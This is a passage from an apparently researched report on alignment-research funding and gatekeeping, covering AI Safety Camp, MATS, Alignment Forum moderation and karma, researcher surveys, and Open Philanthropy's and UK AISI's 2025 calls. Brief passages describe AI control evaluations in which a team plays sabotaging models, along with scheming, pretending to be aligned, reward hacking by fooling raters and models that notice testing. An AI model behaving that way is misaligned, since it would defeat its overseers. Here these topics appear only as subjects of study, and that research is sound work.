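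They estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of participants become new researchers because of the camp. At that rate, a 100-person camp costing $60,000 to $300,000 would spend $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. For comparison, a year of LTFF support for someone learning to do safety research cost about $53,000.

These figures could be much too kind. In a survey that 24 people answered, only four called the camp pivotal to their move into alignment. If nobody who ignored the survey felt the same, the rate is four out of 249, or 1.6 per cent, and the cost of each new researcher rises to between about $37,000 and $187,000. The camp also attracts people who already care about AI safety, and some of the eight might have found another way in. (Arb's directors were camp alumni, which Holton and Yagudin disclose.)

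For a funder in 2024, a bigger problem was that the evaluation didn't address Habryka's complaint that later camps had weaker leads. The survey went to participants from every camp, but the career tracing stopped at the sixth, in 2022, which had several established mentors. Neither measured research quality. The only evidence against the complaint in the discussion was Bushnaq's impression, from a brief look, that the 2024 projects were no worse on average than those of 2022.

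Still, the camp has published more about its effects than its richer competitors. It was the only one of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. None of the 17 had compared its participants with similar people it had rejected. Kidd replied that the camp had commissioned the study because it was short of money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to do so. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never released the results.

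Without comparison groups, two programmes can easily take credit for the same success. The camp counts two founders of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, among its alumni. MATS quotes one founder, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Hobbhahn, who attended both programmes, said in the 2024 discussion that MATS had mattered more but that the camp was perhaps 50 times cheaper and worth continuing.

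### The camp survived

The appeal narrowly succeeded. Donors gave enough to pay AI Safety Camp's two staff for one more edition after the ninth, which had a record 159 participants, according to the camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. Applications for the tenth edition, in 2025, rose by 65 per cent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $30,000 through evaluators with budgets for quick grants, but no main grant. One evaluator called themselves "a big believer in this project", but the fund explained that about 100 projects were competing for its money.

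AI Safety Camp told donors that it needed $40,000 to host 25 projects for its eleventh edition. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* records that the Survival and Flourishing Fund then awarded the camp $200,000 in the fund's 2025 round, including a $110,000 pledge to match other donations. In early 2026, Ellen again asked the public for money in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, with a minimum of $20,000 and a goal of $90,000.

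A fund whose evaluator had shown little interest in 2023 became one of the camp's larger backers two years later, while Ellen was still running the camp. The projects may have improved, but a change of evaluators is at least as likely an explanation. Either way, the earlier refusals did not reflect a settled view across the whole field.

### A stream for future grantmakers

Coefficient Giving now uses MATS to train people in grantmaking. Four members of its technical AI safety team, which made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, mentor a stream in the San Francisco Bay Area. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* page describes the fellows' work as that of a junior grantmaker. Fellows investigate grants with their mentor, process incoming proposals, interview outside experts about neglected projects, and may draft part of a future request for proposals.

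This could make the funder more open to unusual work. Coefficient Giving has said it refuses good proposals for lack of staff time, and a fellow has time to read them. Drafting part of a call usually involves a long literature review and many conversations with outsiders. A fellow who did this for mild optimisation would soon know more about it than most grantmakers. A paragraph on the topic in a call could also bring in applicants who would otherwise assume nobody wanted their work.

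It could also make grantmakers more alike. The team looks for good general judgement and signs of a background in AI safety, such as relevant papers, a job at a safety organisation or a place in an earlier mentorship programme. These requirements are reasonable, but most people who meet them have already learned what the field considers promising. Two of the four mentors list interpretability among their areas, and none lists theory. Fellows who later join other funders will bring the standards they learned at the largest one.

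The formula for averaging correlated judgements shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose two grantmakers assess a proposal and two fellows then add their opinions. If all four make independent errors, the fellows' opinions halve the variance of the average, from 0.5σ² to 0.25σ². If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only from 0.9σ² to 0.85σ². The fellows would still save their mentors a lot of work but would catch very few of the mentors' mistakes.

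Coefficient Giving could get more independent verdicts from the same number of people if fellows wrote them down before hearing their mentors' views, and if some fellows came from fields where nobody had yet taught them which alignment agendas to take seriously.

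## The Alignment Forum: who is read, and what researchers think of the field

Many people who finish a project in a mentorship programme will post it on LessWrong to find readers, and hope that it also reaches the AI Alignment Forum, a site for established researchers that the LessWrong team launched in 2018. The forum's founders, quoted in EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, say that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal instead. Like a journal, the forum affects which work other researchers see.

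### Who may post

According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the forum had 50 to 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. They worked at organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and Open Philanthropy, or with people who did. Newcomers could become members if their LessWrong posts were repeatedly promoted and several members were excited about their work.

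Everybody else can either post on LessWrong and wait for a member or moderator to notice, or submit to the forum directly. Moderators promise to decide on direct submissions within three days and to give at least a one-sentence reason for a refusal. In both cases the text appears on LessWrong immediately, so a refused author can still find readers there. A board that includes representatives of the main alignment organisations oversees major decisions.

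Moderators introduced direct submission after a public complaint, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021). The complainant had spent months on a review of 70 interpretability papers, written with Owen Shen, and had applied for membership three times, but could get an answer only through a personal contact. The complainant had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than this review onto the forum.

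A moderator apologised for the silence but defended the high bar. Before the launch, almost every researcher the team consulted had said they wouldn't take part in an open forum, because those are mostly bad. Members also choose what others read, so the moderator compared them to a journal's editors rather than its authors. The team had considered the complainant for membership and decided against it. But the moderator admitted to "a particular blindspot around transparency work" (interpretability), because much of it appeared in computer science journals that the moderators did not follow closely. The moderator thought the decision might look silly later.

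This is a rare refusal with a documented reason, and it shows how people can misjudge a subject because they have all read the same things. The moderators knew abstract theory about agents fairly well and had neglected a subject that later became one of the field's most popular, which is the opposite of what proponents of non-maximising designs might suspect. When the forum asked 34 early users what they wanted to read, they rated MIRI-style theory 4.4 out of 5 and machine learning research 4.2. The first introduction the forum recommended to newcomers was *Embedded Agency*, which discusses quantilizers.

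The moderator said that a handful of members did almost all the promotion, and one member admitted to never having promoted anyone else's post. If the few who promote posts don't follow a subject, a post about it can stay on LessWrong even though nobody decided to leave it there.

Posting work on the forum makes it easier to find. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a map of the field, the reviewers went through every Alignment Forum post and every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv. *An Alignment Journal* (2026) announces a peer-reviewed journal for foundational research, which may soon give theorists another place to publish and should guarantee that at least a few people read each serious submission.

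### How votes work

Readers on both sites vote posts up or down, and the resulting points are called karma. A user's karma is the sum of the points on everything they have written. In *Vote Strength*, jimrandomh explains how it determines how much their votes count.

| Voter's karma | Points from an ordinary vote | Points from a strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
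| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

LessWrong ranks recent posts on its home page by a formula that favours newer posts and those with more points. Moderators decide which posts appear there by default. They also pick about three posts a week for a mailing list, which had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

The weights are meant to give more say to people who have earned the community's trust. One user commenting on LessWrong's *Vote Strength* recalled that the weights were also meant to stop waves of new users from swamping the site's culture. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that the Effective Altruism Forum's similar system makes groupthink worse, because a fairly small number of people can decide what everyone else sees.

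The effect can be large. Suppose 16 people vote for a post: one with a strong vote worth 13 points, five with votes worth 2 and ten with votes worth 1. The post gets 33 points. If all 16 are equally good judges and vote independently, their weighted verdict is only about as reliable as that of

33² / (13² + 5 × 2² + 10 × 1²) ≈ 5.5

people with equal votes. The weights can still improve the result if the person with the strong vote is a much better judge than the others. Independence is doubtful in any case, since voters see the current score before they vote.

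### New rules on AI-written text

In March 2025 LessWrong banned first-time writers from submitting any text written by AI. Established users could still use AI as an assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything and spent at least a minute on every 50 words. AI agents could post only together with a human who took responsibility, unless the agent had little-known information that it believed would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

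By March 2026 LessWrong had replaced its rules on AI writing for established users. Authors must now put text that an AI wrote or substantially rewrote into a block labelled with the model's name. They may still use AI for research, transcription and light editing without a label. Software that automatically rejected new users' posts if they looked too much like AI writing now does the same to established users' posts, with a lower threshold than before. The moderators' main reason is that readers want to know what the author believes, and an author who is asked to defend a sentence should not have to reply that an AI wrote it.

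Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, objected that the rules seemed to require labels on several popular posts that Nanda had dictated and an AI had tidied up. Moderators checked four of them, found that each scored zero on the detector, and said they were fine. They also offered to check heavily edited posts before publication. A less well-known author may not know whom to ask for such a quick answer.

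The rules could affect unusual research because AI now drafts some of it. Claude wrote the text of the 2026 paper on human power by Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, so anyone posting it in full would have to put nearly all of it in labelled blocks. LessWrong warns that a new user's post made up mostly of such blocks is unlikely to be approved. This is hardest on people who have good ideas but struggle to write them up. One user left two comments in the same discussion; the one Claude helped write got 13 upvotes and the other got 1.

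On the other hand, moderators described a "daily deluge" of AI-written posts from new users. If they let all of these through, a good idea from an unknown author would be even harder to find.

### How readers received non-maximising work

The Alignment Forum accepted the first four posts in Heitzig's SatisfIA series on aspiration-based agents, an unorthodox agenda. A fifth post, which gives two more models of the damage from misaligned optimisation, appeared only on LessWrong. Nobody has said publicly whether moderators refused it, overlooked it or never received it.

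LessWrong's *Satisficer* page lists 20 posts on related subjects. The most popular are Turner's argument that satisficers tend to seek power and Cleo Nardo's *Game Theory without Argmax*, which extends game theory to agents that don't maximise ("argmax" means picking the highest-scoring option). The table compares these two posts and Armstrong's old objection with the SatisfIA series.

| Post | Year | View of non-maximising agents | Points | Comments |
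|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner on satisficers and power | 2021 | Critical | 86 | 8 |
| *Game Theory without Argmax*, part 1 | 2023 | Favourable | 78 | 18 |
| SatisfIA, introduction | 2024 | Favourable | 44 | 4 |
| Armstrong on satisficers becoming maximisers | 2011 | Critical | 38 | 70 |
| *Game Theory without Argmax*, part 2 | 2023 | Favourable | 31 | 14 |
| SatisfIA, basic algorithm | 2024 | Favourable | 18 | 2 |
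| SatisfIA, dealing with complexity | 2024 | Favourable | 13 | 3 |
| SatisfIA, safety criteria | 2024 | Favourable | 10 | 0 |
| SatisfIA, further models of damage | 2024 or later | Favourable | 6 | 0 |

Readers do not seem to have punished work for doubting maximisation, since the favourable posts did not do clearly worse than the critical ones. Nardo's first post got nearly as many points as Turner's, and SatisfIA's introduction got more than Armstrong's classic objection. SatisfIA's introduction ranks fifth among the 20 posts on the page, half of which have 20 points or fewer.

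The later SatisfIA posts seem to have scored lower because of an ordinary loss of readers. SatisfIA's score fell by 59 per cent from the first part to the second, and the score of Nardo's series fell by 60 per cent. Both series get more mathematical as they go on.

These numbers are weak evidence, though. One person with 100,000 karma could double the score of SatisfIA's post on complexity with a single strong vote. The posts span 13 years, during which the number of readers and the weight of their votes changed. Turner was already well known on the site by 2021. The scores also combine votes from forum members and all other LessWrong users, so they don't show what alignment researchers in particular thought. People who open a post about satisficers are probably more interested in the subject than most.

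The comments are more discouraging for SatisfIA, whose five posts drew nine in total, while Armstrong's single post drew 70. A research group without money needs criticism from experienced people more than it needs points, and SatisfIA got very little criticism on the forum. Readers may have found nothing to object to, or may not have wanted to work through the algebra. In either case, the idea would have gone without a proper assessment, though not because of groupthink.

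### What researchers think of the field

In the spring of 2024, AE Studio, a company that pursues alignment approaches it considers neglected, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on their views of the field. The company recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and published the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Most respondents were under 30, about nine in ten were men, and 18 per cent helped to lead an alignment organisation.

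Participants rated their agreement with statements about the field on a five-point scale, then rated how much they thought the community as a whole agreed. This allowed a comparison between researchers' own views and their impressions of the community's views.

Most respondents did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They also did not think that existing agendas covered the range of plausible approaches well. AE Studio later said that fewer than one in ten expected current methods to succeed in time.

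The researchers were most excited about testing models for dangerous behaviour and about interpretability. They were least excited about theoretical work, a category that included provably safe designs and corrigibility and would probably include aspiration-based agents. They predicted this ranking accurately but misjudged each other's views on several other questions.

| Question | What researchers expected others to think | What researchers thought |
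|---|---|---|
| Will AGI arrive within five years? | Yes | Mostly no |
| Can alignment research and advances in AI's abilities go together? | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
| Should alignment draw on more disciplines? | Lukewarm | More than 55 per cent agreed |
| Will there be significant progress on alignment before AGI? | Little hope | Considerably more hope |

The mistaken guesses fit Janis's description of people who keep their doubts to themselves. For example, if most researchers would welcome more disciplines but think their colleagues are indifferent, they may not speak up for an applicant from biology or economics.

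The ranking of research directions is evidence against this kind of conformity. If researchers had secretly admired theory but kept quiet because they thought others didn't, their own ratings of it would have been higher than the ratings they predicted others would give, but they weren't. Theory's low standing in 2024 seems to have reflected what researchers really believed, although they may have picked up that belief from each other.

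Members of a conforming group tend to be overconfident about its plans, so Janis would not have predicted researchers' dissatisfaction with the whole field either. But researchers who think the field covers too little ground may not think any particular neglected idea deserves money. AE Studio, which itself works on neglected approaches, took the results as support for pursuing them.

In written answers, some participants called the community small, insular and too much influenced by a few thought leaders. It is hard to know how common this apparent complaint about groupthink was, because AE Studio had a language model summarise the answers, picked out what it found most important and gave no counts.

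Recruitment may also have biased the sample. AE Studio offered to donate $40 per participant to an organisation of the participant's choice, but only for researchers who had grant funding at the time. Researchers whom funders had refused could still answer, but they had less reason to, and they would presumably have been the most critical.

Even so, many of these working researchers seem to have thought better of AI Safety Camp than the funders did. Of the 93 whose answers earned a donation, 37 chose the camp to receive it and 26 chose MATS. Only a few months earlier, the camp had said it might have to close because the main funders wouldn't support it. Some respondents may have chosen it out of sympathy after its public appeal, and some were probably alumni.

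### Newer surveys

Opinion has moved since 2024, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that some researchers now expect current methods to be enough. One of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, left a safety job because there seemed to be "no point" in more speculative alignment work. If this view spreads, attracting people to theoretical agendas will be even harder.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) is the closest later survey to AE Studio's, though none repeats its questions. It covers 59 people who attended a private summit that February. Their estimates of the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses power before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with a median of 25. They agreed much more about timing, and half of them gave a year between 2031 and 2036 as the date by which AGI is as likely as not to arrive. Only 15 per cent named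 technical safety research among the three areas that most needed significantly more resources. It came tenth out of 14, well behind advocacy and policy.

A commenter described the survey as an echo chamber. The commenter said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, asked them to read memos by leading proponents of those ideas, polled them and then announced that leaders in the field agreed. The commenter guessed that the guests represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. The organiser conceded that the effect was real but thought it was small.

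Another commenter listed groups that think quite differently, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers and people at Anthropic. The commenter suggested judging a meeting's diversity by whether it invites the strongest critics of the consensus from each group. That is a better test than counting organisations, and a funder could use it for a panel of evaluators.

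*Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a 2026 series of polls, likewise found that people had very different intuitions about where the community stood. Researchers can hardly conform to a consensus if they disagree about what it is, but they can still conform to what they think it is.

### The same people at several gates

Some people influence both whose work is read and whose work is funded. The clearest example is Oliver Habryka, who heads the organisation that runs the forum and was first author on its launch document, *Introducing the AI Alignment Forum (FAQ)* (Habryka, 2018). He has also evaluated grants for the LTFF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and whose writings are still among its core readings, is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons.

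When several funders rely on the same adviser, one person's mistake can count several times. Suppose three funders each have an even chance of liking a good but strange proposal. The chance that at least one likes it is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5 per cent, if they judge independently, but only 50 per cent if all three rely on the same adviser. Something like this happened to AI Safety Camp when Habryka assessed it for two funds and neither filled the gap in its budget.

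Overlap between a forum and a fund can also help an unusual agenda, because an agenda needs both readers and money. If two people decide on these independently, each with an even chance of saying yes, the agenda gets both 25 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if one person decides on both. Overlapping roles can therefore help an odd idea that this person happens to like, but make things worse for one they don't.

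The best defence of the overlap is that few people can judge this work well. The forum moderator who answered the 2021 complaint said the team was short of people it would trust with the job, and estimated that giving feedback on every submission would take two or three full-time staff. The LTFF had similar trouble finding part-time managers. Someone who reads the forum every day is also more likely to know whether a proposal repeats old work. Keeping such a person out of grantmaking would make funders' judgements more independent but probably less accurate.

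Someone who holds several roles can still disagree with the consensus. The commenter who wanted the strongest critics of the consensus at the summit named Yudkowsky and Habryka as the obvious choices from MIRI's circle. Habryka's influence may therefore do more to spread a minority view than to enforce the majority's.

SatisfIA's experience suggests that decisions about funding and forum acceptance can also be separate. Habryka had been "unexcited" about almost all of AI Safety Camp's recent project leads, but the forum his organisation runs accepted four posts from SatisfIA, one of the camp's projects. There is no public record of what he thought of SatisfIA itself, or of whether anyone asked him to fund it.

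## Two open calls of 2025: Open Philanthropy and the UK Alignment Project

A researcher who knows nobody at a fund can still answer a public call for proposals. In 2025, Open Philanthropy and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each opened a large call for alignment research. Both published lists of what they wanted, so outsiders can see which ideas they welcomed, which they discouraged and which they didn't mention.

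### How Open Philanthropy chose its areas

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months, and more if enough good applications came in. In all of 2024 it had spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas, which staff chose after consulting technical advisers. Staff warned that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not meant to show which problems matter most. They starred their eight favourite areas and marked with a dagger three where they would set a high bar.

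| Group of areas | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking language models and defending them | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour, such as pretending to be aligned | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Making models' internals easier to understand | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Seven of the eight favourites mainly call for experiments on language models. In a control evaluation, for example, one team designs a system that gets useful work out of AI models while watching for sabotage. A second team plays the part of malicious models and tries to do harm before the first team shuts them down.

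Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, a companion guide to the call, suggests projects for each area. Many extend a particular paper, for instance by repeating a control evaluation in a more realistic setting. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. That is plenty of room to propose extending a paper the evaluator has read, but an applicant with an unfamiliar framework could spend most of it on definitions.

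Evaluators can reasonably stick to subjects they can judge, but their blind spots then affect which topics are listed as well as how they judge proposals.

### Theory, and the areas with a dagger

Open Philanthropy did want some theory. One favourite area was estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to turn up in tests. If a model does something terrible in one conversation out of a billion, a test of a million random conversations has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it. Researchers hope to estimate such probabilities from the model's internal workings instead. The guide encourages them to practise on events common enough that ordinary testing can check their estimates.

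Another area, marked with neither a star nor a dagger, was the theory of inductive biases. Many networks could fit the same training data, and an inductive bias is the tendency of training to find some of them rather than others. A good theory might predict whether training is likely to produce a scheming model. But Open Philanthropy thought that experiments were usually a more sensible way to answer questions about current models. It required theorists to avoid assumptions that fail in realistic cases, and to choose work that could eventually apply to systems such as language models.

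The most open-ended research was in the three areas with a dagger:

- New kinds of language model that are easier to understand.
- Conceptual work on AI risk, including basic questions about agency, such as how to recognise an agent and which superintelligent minds would remain stable or coherent.
- "Moonshots", meaning entirely new agendas for aligning systems far more capable than people.

Open Philanthropy was cautious about all three areas, although it called them promising in the abstract. It thought that new architectures and conceptual work had long attracted more interest than their tractability justified, and that moonshots had failed to make clear progress. It also admitted that its staff "may lack the expertise" to tell useful proposals in these areas from misguided ones.

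The complaint about slow progress is a judgement of quality, though of a whole subject rather than any particular proposal. MIRI's experience gives it some support. The admission about expertise is different, because a funder that turns down a proposal because nobody on its staff can assess it hasn't found the proposal weak. This can happen even when the staff don't think alike. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had the same difficulty with MIRI and commissioned outside reviews. In 2025 it advised applicants who were considering several areas to avoid those marked with a dagger.

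That advice probably saved some people from wasting time on an application. Because of it, some unusual proposals may also never have reached the funder, and even a complete record of refusals would not include them.

The high bar is hard to reconcile with part of Open Philanthropy's case for the call. Open Philanthropy was far from confident that any existing technique would still work on systems much more capable than people, and thought that finding one that did would take fundamental research. Yet it applied the high bar to the area most directly about finding such techniques. It softened this by offering planning grants of three or six months, which would let people with a moonshot develop it, talk to advisers and occasionally run a small pilot.

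### Would a non-maximising proposal have fitted?

None of the 21 areas was specifically about agents that don't maximise, but researchers could have fitted such work into several of them.

A theorist might have applied to study whether a satisficer that can rewrite its own code would stay a satisficer, one of the questions about which minds are stable. They would have needed a strong record in philosophically difficult subjects and, ideally, a way to connect the work to experiments.

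Open Philanthropy would have counted SatisfIA's aspiration-based agents as a moonshot. Applicants had to explain how their agenda would prevent scheming or avoid the problem altogether. SatisfIA's volunteers could have argued that a decision rule written by hand leaves less room for hidden goals than one that emerges from training. They would have had more trouble showing some opportunity for real-world feedback, which Open Philanthropy wanted, and meeting its preference for approaches that might match language models in their use of computing power. A planning grant might have paid for the comparison with a maximiser that the volunteers had planned but didn't include in their 2024 paper.

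An experiment on quantilizers would have been the easiest to place, though not in the area that might seem most obvious. That area, one of the favourites, asked for new ways to prevent a model's worst behaviour but excluded methods that filter or process a model's output. Drawing ten answers and keeping the best would therefore not have qualified. Training a model to be a quantilizer might have qualified, but how to do that is still an open problem.

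The area on "reward hacking", which had no dagger, was a better fit. Reward hacking here means tricking human raters into giving undeserved high scores. Researchers could train an automated rater on people's judgements, then compare the best of ten answers with the best of ten thousand. If picking from the larger pool produces many more answers that fool the rater, that would be direct evidence for optimising less hard.

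The same idea would therefore have had to meet an ordinary standard if proposed as an experiment, but a high one if proposed as theory. This supports the complaint that funders neglect theory more than it supports the complaint that they dislike non-maximising agents.

Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside the 21 areas listed in its call, though it gave priority to work within them. There seems to be no public list of the grants from the call, so outsiders can't tell whether any proposals outside those areas were funded, or how proposals in the areas marked with a dagger fared.

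### The Alignment Project's list

UK AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. Open Philanthropy had started from what its evaluators knew, but UK AISI wrote that it had deliberately focused its research agenda on areas that "the AI safety community currently underrates".

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* names eleven areas, running roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental:

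1. information theory and cryptography
2. computational complexity theory
3. economic theory and game theory
4. probabilistic methods
5. learning theory
6. evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
7. cognitive science
8. interpretability
9. benchmark design and evaluation
10. methods for further training of models and for drawing out their abilities
11. AI control

*Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

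Proposals had to address at least one of two questions: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. Non-maximising designs are an attempt to answer the second, and an algorithm with proofs about its behaviour could have fit under the topic of guarantees in reinforcement learning.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* also invites proposals on problems outside its own list. For further ideas, it refers readers to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. These lists are useful, but they come from some of the field's most established organisations, so they are unlikely to include many problems the field has overlooked.

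UK AISI acknowledged that it gave some areas far more detail than others, largely because its teams or their collaborators had worked on them. For example, many of the alignment questions were about debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge a question the person couldn't settle alone.

Seven expert advisers guide the project's direction, including the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, the psychologist and neuroscientist Marcelo Mattar, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood. Their backgrounds are more varied than those of the technical advisers who judged MIRI's relevance for Open Philanthropy in 2016. In statements published by UK AISI, Goldwasser and another adviser, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, say they favour approaches with provable guarantees, which someone proposing quantilizers or aspiration-based agents could have offered.

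### From 800 applications to 60 grants

UK AISI's *How to apply* and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) set out the procedure:

1. Applicants submit a short expression of interest.
2. UK AISI's "research sponsors" judge it for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver.
3. Shortlisted applicants spend three or four weeks improving their proposal with a sponsor.
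4. A panel that excludes the sponsors assesses the full proposal, and a selection board decides. Each funder in the coalition may also apply its own criteria.

Keeping sponsors off the final panel is a good safeguard, because people who have helped to write a proposal tend to want it to win. But it matters most for proposals that pass the early screening. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60. About seven in eight applications failed at the first stage, while about three in five of those shortlisted were funded. Unusual ideas never reached the independent panel if a sponsor didn't see the point of them.

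The first stage was also meant to be quick. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and UK AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week later. If it kept to this timetable and most applications arrived near the deadline, the sponsors had to review about a hundred a day between them.

A proposal had to pass on all five criteria, so strength on one could not make up for weakness on another. Suppose reviewers mark each criterion out of ten and the pass mark is five (UK AISI hasn't published any such marks). A proposal that gets ten for innovation, eight each for relevance, feasibility and team, and four for actionability would fail despite averaging 7.6, while one that gets five on everything would pass.

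Actionability is probably the hardest of the five criteria for abstract work on agents to meet. It calls for tangible results, a plan for getting them to people who can use them, and some thought about what companies or regulators need. Innovation was also compulsory and meant originality beyond small improvements to existing work, so a competent but routine extension of a well-known paper should have failed. Open Philanthropy's guide, by contrast, encouraged many such extensions.

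The rules were otherwise fairly open to outsiders. UK AISI had no preference between theory and experiment, or between large teams and one or two people. Lead applicants needed an employment contract with a host organisation, which ruled out most doctoral students, but UK AISI could match independent researchers with a host to handle the money. Applicants with no record of delivering relevant work were less likely to succeed.

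The roughly 700 unsuccessful research teams got no individual feedback, although those on the shortlist had received advice from a sponsor. Writing out reasons for that many applications would have taken a great deal of time. Without those reasons, however, nobody outside UK AISI can use the largest known set of refusals in alignment research to distinguish quality filtering from groupthink.

UK AISI invited unsuccessful applicants to revise their proposals for later rounds. In February 2026, it expected to open a new round that summer. But by August, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

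### What the Alignment Project funded

By the time UK AISI announced the winners in February 2026, the project had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The website later described the whole sum as awarded, which would make the average grant about £450,000.

Eleven of the funded projects give some idea of the range, though they are not a random sample, because the descriptions come from institutions announcing their own successes. UK AISI described three. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two, and Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four in Canada. The other two descriptions come from the Toulouse School of Economics, in *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), and ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026).

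| Researchers | Approach | What they want to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Economics | Which rules, incentives and memories would keep an AI system both safe and useful |
| Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | Economics | How to design people's interactions with AI systems that may be misaligned |
| Zhijing Jin | Game theory | What can be proved about the safety of several AI agents working together |
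| Ben Van Roy | Mathematical modelling | How training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system |
| John Duchi, Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Statistics and preferences | What data agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences |
| Bei Jiang | Statistics | How to estimate the probability of very rare failures |
| Linglong Kong | Statistics | Whether further training can reliably correct behaviour that resists it |
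| Yonatan Kahn | Physics | How models learn, using simulated particle physics data where the truth is known |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Training methods | Whether a different training algorithm makes the resulting model more predictable |
| A team at ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Experiments on models | How to test models that notice when someone is testing them |
| LawZero | Agent design | Whether an AI system can be useful without much agency |

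Much of this varied list is theoretical. Bergemann and Morris work on mechanism design, the economics of writing rules under which self-interested people still produce a good result, as in a well-run auction. They also want to study "memory design". Developers can make an AI system forget things on purpose, which rule-writers can't do with human participants.

Researchers from an unfamiliar discipline may still bring familiar assumptions. Economists who use standard mechanism design assume that each participant chooses whatever is best for itself, so they may be as used to thinking about maximisers as anyone at MIRI. Of the eleven projects, only LawZero's clearly starts from an unusual idea of what an AI system should be. LawZero wants one part of its system to propose hypotheses and another, with as little agency as possible, to check them.

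LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is also one of the Alignment Project's seven advisers. Guiding a fund's direction is a different role from judging its applications, and UK AISI's rules required it to take conflicts of interest into account from the first review. Still, the grant is weak evidence of how the same proposal would have fared from a stranger.

Most of the other named recipients are established academics. Their success shows that people could get alignment funding without coming up through the field's own programmes, which is evidence against one closed circle controlling all of it. It is weaker evidence that an unknown person with a strange idea could do the same. According to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the winners came from eight countries. No applicants from the other 34 or so countries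 won, perhaps because alignment researchers are concentrated in a few places.

Bei Jiang's project addresses a problem close to one of Open Philanthropy's favourites, estimating rare misbehaviour. Two funders with different procedures both thought the problem worth funding, which is mild evidence that it is a good one. Nobody has said publicly whether either funder received a proposal on satisficers, quantilizers or aspiration-based agents.

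### From reading applications to recruiting founders

While UK AISI was finishing its first round, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, was becoming less interested in open calls. On 25 January 2026 it closed a request for proposals that it had hoped to keep open indefinitely, because it wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling important gaps.

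The request that Coefficient Giving closed in January covered AI governance, meaning policy, law and the rules that AI companies adopt, according to its *Request for Proposals*. The separate technical call had closed to applications on schedule in April 2025, though the form stayed open until July of that year, mainly for people whom staff had asked to revise their proposals. That call was still closed in July 2026. The January closure therefore didn't affect a theorist with a new design for an agent, who already had no technical call to apply to.

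At least one other call was still open in March, when UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) announced to the university's researchers that Coefficient Giving was inviting proposals for bringing new people into work on AI risk.

Under the newer approach, staff decide what the field lacks, find someone to start a project and help them get it going. In May 2026 a manager at Coefficient Giving, advertising for more grantmakers, gave examples of projects the staff wanted, including a credible scorecard for AI companies, better monitoring of models' written reasoning and more independent auditors. The manager thought dozens of new projects were needed and many critical gaps had attracted no good applications.

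Technical staff do something similar. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, the fellows on its technical team assess in writing how important, neglected and tractable possible projects are, and pitch neglected work to people who might do it. Someone with no plans to apply might then get an offer of money. But the staff have to hear of an idea before they can look for someone to work on it.

### Are grantmakers really so scarce?

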